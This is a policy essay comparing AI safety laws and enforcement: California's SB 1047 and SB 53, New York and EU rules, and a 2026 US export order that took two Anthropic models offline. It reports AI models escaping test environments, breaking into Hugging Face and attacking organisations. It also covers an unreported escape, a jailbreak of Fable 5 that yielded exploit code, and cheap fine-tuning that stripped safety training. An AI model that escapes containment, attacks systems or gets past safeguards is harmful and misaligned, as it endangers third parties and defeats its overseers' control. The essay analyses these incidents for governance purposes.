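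The state attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack counted as critical. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which might have been far larger.

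### What the shutdown duty left out

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, the covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives the developer controlled. A developer could therefore have complied while other people kept running copies of its model outside its control.

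SB 1047's shutdown requirement did not cover every future copy of a model. The drafters thus accepted that nobody can recall published weights, which is the first premise of the argument that law comes too late. They had little choice. Developers had to have a way to shut down a model in place before training began, so a requirement covering every future copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

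The same restriction applied to the duties to protect derivatives from theft and tampering and to report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. It did not apply to the release ban, so a developer publishing weights had to decide correctly beforehand whether it could release them, but had very few duties afterwards. Under the final text, a developer could break the law by publishing weights that somebody else then misused, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability, too, as limited to models that developers "directly control".

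A second shutdown duty fell on companies that rent out computing. They had to be able to cut off customers using enough computing to train a covered model, including customers who were only running one. The bill applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and could complete 10^26 operations in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

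Someone running a downloaded model on one rented machine would not have come near this.

### How the bill changed

Early versions of SB 1047 came closer than the final bill to regulating capability directly. The April 2024 text required developers to consider whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability" in their models. Those that could were exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The final version replaced this test with standards of reasonable care and unreasonable risk, which leave more room to weigh safeguards and benefits.

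The early text also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they were likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. This would have kept models of that capability covered as training became more efficient. Legislators dropped this provision and added the $100 million condition, under which models of the same capability can fall outside the law as training gets cheaper.

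The bill's first definition of a shutdown included copies on computers held by "a person", without specifying the developer. Publishers of open-weight models feared that they would have to switch off strangers' copies, and Wiener narrowed the wording. Under early versions, the original developer also remained responsible for a model no matter how much someone else retrained it.

The state's role also shrank. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a new state body that would oversee the development of these models. By August the body had become a nine-member board whose main job was to approve regulations, such as new thresholds. One seat was for a member of the open-source community.

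### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens its analysis with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of risks as serious as human extinction. For open weights, the supporters' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

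1. A developer cannot take back weights it has published.
2. Nobody who comes after the developer can reliably prevent a catastrophic misuse.
3. A developer that cannot rule out such a misuse should therefore keep the weights.

Opponents, including Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, answered that no developer can guarantee what other people will do with a general tool. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that nobody would make motors if their makers were held responsible for the bombs.

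The comparison to a motor fits SB 1047 poorly, because a bomb maker can buy a motor anywhere and the bill counted only harms that a model caused or materially enabled. It also required reasonable care, a much weaker standard than a guarantee of safety. But a court would have decided what was unreasonable only after the event, perhaps a disaster. A company that gives its weights away earns little from each release, so its lawyers might well have advised against publishing even a fairly safe model.

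The supporters' rule would still allow many releases if developers can reliably test the most dangerous version of a model that others might make. A developer does not need to predict what strangers will do if it can establish that the model would give them little help in causing harm. OpenAI tried to do this with its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Without trustworthy tests, developers cannot rule out catastrophe for any sufficiently capable model, and the opponents were right that the rule would come close to a ban.

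### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose what to regulate. He did not mention the shutdown duty or open weights, which had dominated much of the debate. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

Newsom's first reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Events soon supported this argument. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, and the company put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. A month later, R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model built on V3, came close to the best American models on several tests.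 But this is a reason to cover more models, and it doesn't explain why the most capable ones should be left unregulated. Newsom could have asked for a bill without the $100 million condition.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". This objection makes sense for mistakes, which matter more in a hospital than in a toy, but less sense for deliberate misuse, since someone designing a weapon at home is not using the system in a setting that a regulator would recognise as high-risk. The publisher of an open-weight model also cannot know in advance where it will be used. The point about basic functions exaggerates the burden, because the bill's duties fell on developers and large computing providers. A shop that used a covered model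 to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

His last objection was that regulation should rest on an empirical study of how AI capabilities were developing. That was reasonable in 2024, when there was little evidence for catastrophic risk. But the bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their models and keep the results.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes a complaint that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms can both be true, since a size threshold can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. But they call for different remedies, and Newsom did not choose between them.

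### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators weakened it further after lobbying by the technology industry.

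SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops the cost condition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's text also requires them to summarise for the state the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent.

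Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The restrictions bind someone who downloads the weights only if a licence imposes them. A developer can be fined for a false statement of intended uses, but a model may be able to do a great deal that its developer did not intend.

SB 53 does not prohibit any model capability or release. The closest it comes is requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking skill, publishing them would break the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

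In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a hosted coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models with both strong hacking skills and the ability to work independently for long periods. In such a case, a regulator has to interpret a document that the company wrote, and the company can loosen the wording in the next version.

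The law does little about downloaded copies. Frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, but that duty ends once the weights are released, as SB 1047's shutdown duty would have. Someone who modifies a model counts as a developer only if they use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves, so almost nobody who fine-tunes an open-weight model will ever have to file a report.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53 and drop the release ban. When the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial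 regulator will oversee them.

Illinois followed with its own law. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the three states in October, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws therefore govern what developers disclose and how they manage risk, but don't list capabilities that models must lack. They could still influence releases indirectly, because a company that has to publish its test results may prefer not to release a model that did alarmingly badly.

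California added to its law in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on outside checks. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A register makes auditors easier to find, but does not by itself give them any power to stop a release.

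### California's proposals of late 2026

A week after signing those bills, Newsom returned to the idea of a "kill switch", which had been in the bill he vetoed. After several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not yet require a switch and only asked experts to consider one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

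Their recommendations, published on 18 November, call for the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

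On 7 December legislators introduced bills that would put much of this into law. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large AI companies. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would have to deal with severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, is above that threshold.

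Evaluators inside a company could be especially useful for open-weight models. If they had access to the weights, they could fine-tune a model and test the result before anyone outside the company could download it. A suspension order at that stage would keep the model private, whereas an order after publication could only stop the developer from running its own service and distributing the files further.

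SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would act earlier still. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of a company's computing used for research on advanced AI. The company would also have to wait a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research. It could still serve the model to customers during that period, so the delay would restrict the developer more than the public. From April 2027, the rules would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope it will slow AI development.

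Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow the state to set absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. Such limits would be stronger than anything in SB 1047 and would apply before any weights were available to download. They would not cover developers outside California's jurisdiction or those that spent less than $1 billion.

Senators have also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). However, Congress could override all of these bills. Newsweek notes that a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

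## The European Union's AI Act

Californian legislators are still debating whether the state should be able to suspend an AI model, but the European Commission has had a comparable power since 2 August 2026. The power comes from the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. The Act has two main sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and its requirements depend mostly on what the product is for. The second covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and its requirements depend mostly on how capable the model is.

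### Rules that depend on use

The Act bans some uses of AI. Employers may not use it to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Most of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 amendments added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If an employer ran staff photographs through a general-purpose model to find out who was unhappy, the employer would break the law, but the developer would not, even though its model can be used this way.

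Other uses are legal but "high-risk". They include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control, along with safety components in products such as toys. Under the Act, a developer that puts a system or model on the EU market under its own name is a provider. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. For the listed uses, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Some deployers will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. That duty also starts in December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

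A system's "intended purpose" usually determines whether it is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The duties on high-risk systems therefore depend on the use the provider discloses.

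Three companies could sell the same chat assistant, with the same weights and the same skill at comparing CVs, and have different duties under the Act. The first advertises it to personnel departments for screening applicants, so from December 2027 that company has all the high-risk duties. The second describes it as a general office assistant and mentions no particular task. The third does the same, but its terms also forbid customers to turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The second and third companies don't have the high-risk duties because they haven't stated a high-risk purpose.

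If a customer of the second company starts using the assistant to reject applicants, the customer has probably changed its intended purpose. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the customer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes over the duties. The second company must help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The third company does not have to help, because it clearly ruled out high-risk use.

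A provider can thus save work by stating fewer purposes, and save more by adding a sentence to its terms that rules out high-risk use. The customer, who knows much less about how the model works, then has to prove that it is safe to use. However, sales material counts towards the intended purpose, so a company cannot market a model to personnel departments while its terms forbid using it for hiring. Customers who need documents for their own compliance may also prefer a supplier that provides them. Article 25 separately requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide, though it does not specify how this fits with the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk use. Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not, so a developer that publishes weights could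 owe help to a company it has never heard of.

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, but foreseeable misuse does not itself make a system high-risk. A general assistant keeps its classification even though some employers will foreseeably paste CVs into it. The EU's product liability directive, by contrast, requires every manufacturer to allow for foreseeable use, whatever the product's stated purpose.

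This makes the high-risk rules poorly suited to addressing the dangers that lead people to propose capability limits. Designing pathogens is not on the list of high-risk uses, and even if it were, no company would state that its model is for that purpose.

The Act's transparency duties don't depend on a stated purpose. Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark their output in a form that computers can detect. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks. The duties also apply to open-source systems, which are exempt from most of the Act's other rules for systems. But someone who runs a downloaded image generator can often delete the code that adds the mark.

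### Rules that depend on capability

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations because such models have no single intended purpose. The rules have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two extra years to comply.

According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Under the Commission's *Article 53*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Even if a provider names no purposes in its advertising, it must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand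 its capabilities and limitations.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence would presumably not qualify. Companies building on an open-source model may therefore get less information about it than they would about a paid one, although they can test the weights themselves.

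The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, so it could regulate an efficiently trained model that a fixed threshold would miss. SB 1047 gave California no such power over individual models.

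Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not prohibit any specific capability. But its general duty to reduce risk could work much like a capability limit for open-weight models, as could SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

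How strict this limit is depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the Act does not specify. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules, lets each company that signs it set its own criteria for acceptable risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code recognises that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use the model.

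According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission maintains that the duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until it is retired. Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can retire every copy, so the developer's duties could in theory last as long as someone runs a copy, even though the developer cannot control those copies.

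### The one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible when somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The Commission settled this in guidelines dated 18 July 2025 (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*). Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25.

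Compare this with someone who fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 80 novels. At six FLOP per weight per token, the training takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is about 800,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would need about 8 trillion tokens.

Some modifiers can't find out how much computation the original model took. If the original model doesn't pose systemic risk, the guidelines let them use one-third of 10^23 FLOP as the threshold instead. Even this is about 8,000 times the computation used for the fine-tuning in the example.

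The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use up to 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider under this rule. That is ten times the amount at which the law presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk.

A high threshold makes sense because most people who alter a model do nothing dangerous, and reviewing all their paperwork would leave a regulator little time for other work. The European Commission did not want every fine-tuning to count as the creation of a new model, and *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that Hugging Face already hosted more than two million models in 2025.

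But the amount of computation used to modify a model doesn't measure how dangerous the result is. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI could inspect such examples or refuse the customer, but nobody can do either when the modifier has the weights.

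Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes more work, but it can also fall far below the one-third threshold, as the attack by O'Brien and colleagues did. Connecting a model to a search engine or hacking tools requires no training. Someone who posts altered weights as a hobby may not be covered even after using huge amounts of computation, because the Act treats a model as placed on the market only if somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

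Two parts of the Act partly fill this gap. First, the original developer of a systemic-risk model has to assess its risks, which for an open-weight model should include what happens when other people remove its refusals. Second, a modification that produces a high-risk system can bring duties however little computation it uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the modifier may become the system's provider. A firm that spends a few euros fine-tuning a model to rank job applicants could therefore have extensive duties, while somebody who spends the same amount fine-tuning it to explain how to attack a power station has none under the Act. Criminal law may apply to the second person, but usually only after an attack or an attempt.

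### What the Commission's powers can reach

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect of each power depends heavily on where the model's weights are.

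| Power | Hosted model | Weights on a download site | Copies on private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Evaluators can test the version that customers use, with and without safeguards | Evaluators can test the published files and any altered versions they find | Evaluators cannot see what people have changed |
| Restrict or withdraw | The provider can block European customers or close the service | The provider can delete its own files, but other people's uploads remain | No effect |
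| Recall | The provider can disable the model for everyone | The provider can ask business users it knows of to stop | The provider has no means of complying |
| Fine | The threat of a fine gives the provider a strong reason to comply | The threat works only on the original provider, and only if the EU can collect | Usually there is nobody to fine |

When it evaluates a model, the European Commission can get more access than most outside testers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the weights, access to the servers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. With the weights, evaluators could run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, ideally before an open-weight release.

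Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that providers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. But Article 93 covers only providers, and a download site is not the provider of a model that somebody else developed. If a developer deletes its files from Hugging Face at the Commission's request, hundreds of altered versions uploaded by other users may remain. To remove those, the authorities would need the site's cooperation or another law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

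The meaning of "recall" is even less clear. The Act's definition covers only AI systems made available to deployers, a group that excludes private users. Article 93 applies the term to models without redefining it. If a court used the definition for systems, a recall of published weights would not cover copies on private users' computers.

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. This matters because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A developer that sells hosted access in Europe risks losing customers there if it ignores the Commission, but one that only gives its weights away, and has no offices or income in Europe, could probably leave a fine unpaid.

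Article 93 also lets the provider of a systemic-risk model offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, a developer might promise to offer its next model only as a hosted service, which would be easier to enforce than any promise about weights it has already published.

Enforcement also takes expertise. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, says that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them.

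### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first use of these powers concerns hosted and unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares adds that OpenAI's models had also escaped in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, and that OpenAI had failed to file a report on that escape, as the Act required.

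Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had described the Office's first requests to leading developers as covering security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

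In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response before it can impose a fine.

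The companies may have a good defence. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market or goes into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

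The exclusion might not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face is a real company. But OpenAI did not mean to test its models there, so a court might decide that an accidental escape does not count as such testing. The Commission could also rely on its view that duties start with a model's main training run. In that case, the companies may have broken the Act by poorly assessing the risks of their internal research, as people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg.

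Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases, because a company can put a model into service by using it itself. This matters because OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. However, under the Act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", so a model that runs only in a Californian laboratory may still not be covered.

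The Commission would have an easier case if a model already on sale in Europe had been involved in a break-in, because the research exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

The outcome could matter more for open-weight models than for the two companies under investigation. Even if the Commission can act only after a model is on the market, it can still have the provider of a hosted model switch it off. But an open-weight model reaches the market when its developer publishes the weights, and anyone can then copy them.

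The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds a likely infringement of the Act. But if the Act does not apply to a model before release, it is hard to see how a developer could infringe it by preparing to publish a dangerous one. The developer would still have to notify the Commission that the model will exceed the compute threshold, which would warn officials but might not give them legal grounds to stop the release.

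## The June 2026 order that took two hosted models offline

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline in a single evening. Congress had never given the department the power to suspend AI models, so the department used a 2018 statute on exports. The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have taken months.

### From release to return

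On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public as a hosted model and gave a few partners access to Claude Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release.

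Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covered foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, even those who worked for Anthropic.

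Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Lutnick said there was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not give his evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) for the technical evaluations behind his decision, and asked whether other models, including open-weight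 ones, had the same capability.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted until Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and it returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users by name.

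### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. That finding makes it harder to understand why another part of the department had considered the old ones inadequate.

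The published changes concern safeguards and cooperation with the government, not the underlying model's capability. They also don't address nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreigners, the group named in the order, from getting access. The known remedy blocks one technique for all users, regardless of nationality.

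In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

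Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers early access to its most advanced models and provide computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
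- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

Such a scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June. But its first criterion measures marginal risk, so it would favour the developer whenever a rival's model is equally dangerous.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

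Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

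Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some reason to worry, but finds no precedent for applying this regulation to all foreigners.

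The larger legal problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

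In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers what else might count as the export. Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the fault. The model's answers are another possibility, because export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.

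Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers. It also considers an argument based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, the government could argue that giving them access amounts to giving them the technology.

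Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count as an export either. This argument is strong as a reading of the existing rules but weaker as a case for what the rules should be, because Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.

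Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

An agency issued the order, not Congress. Congress had granted a general power over emerging technologies in 2018, years before these models existed, and officials decided that it covered them. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The four House members asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 statute requires for emerging technologies. Rozenshtein thinks that if the government is going to switch models off, Congress should set standards and a procedure for it, as several later bills would.

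### Arguments for and against the order

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the results gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability, so it could hardly object to officials taking that ability seriously. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

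There is also a good argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. Officials can restore a suspended model, as they did after 18 days, but they can't undo the damage if someone uses a model left online to attack a hospital or a power grid. This doesn't explain why the government should keep the evidence from the company that has to fix the problem.

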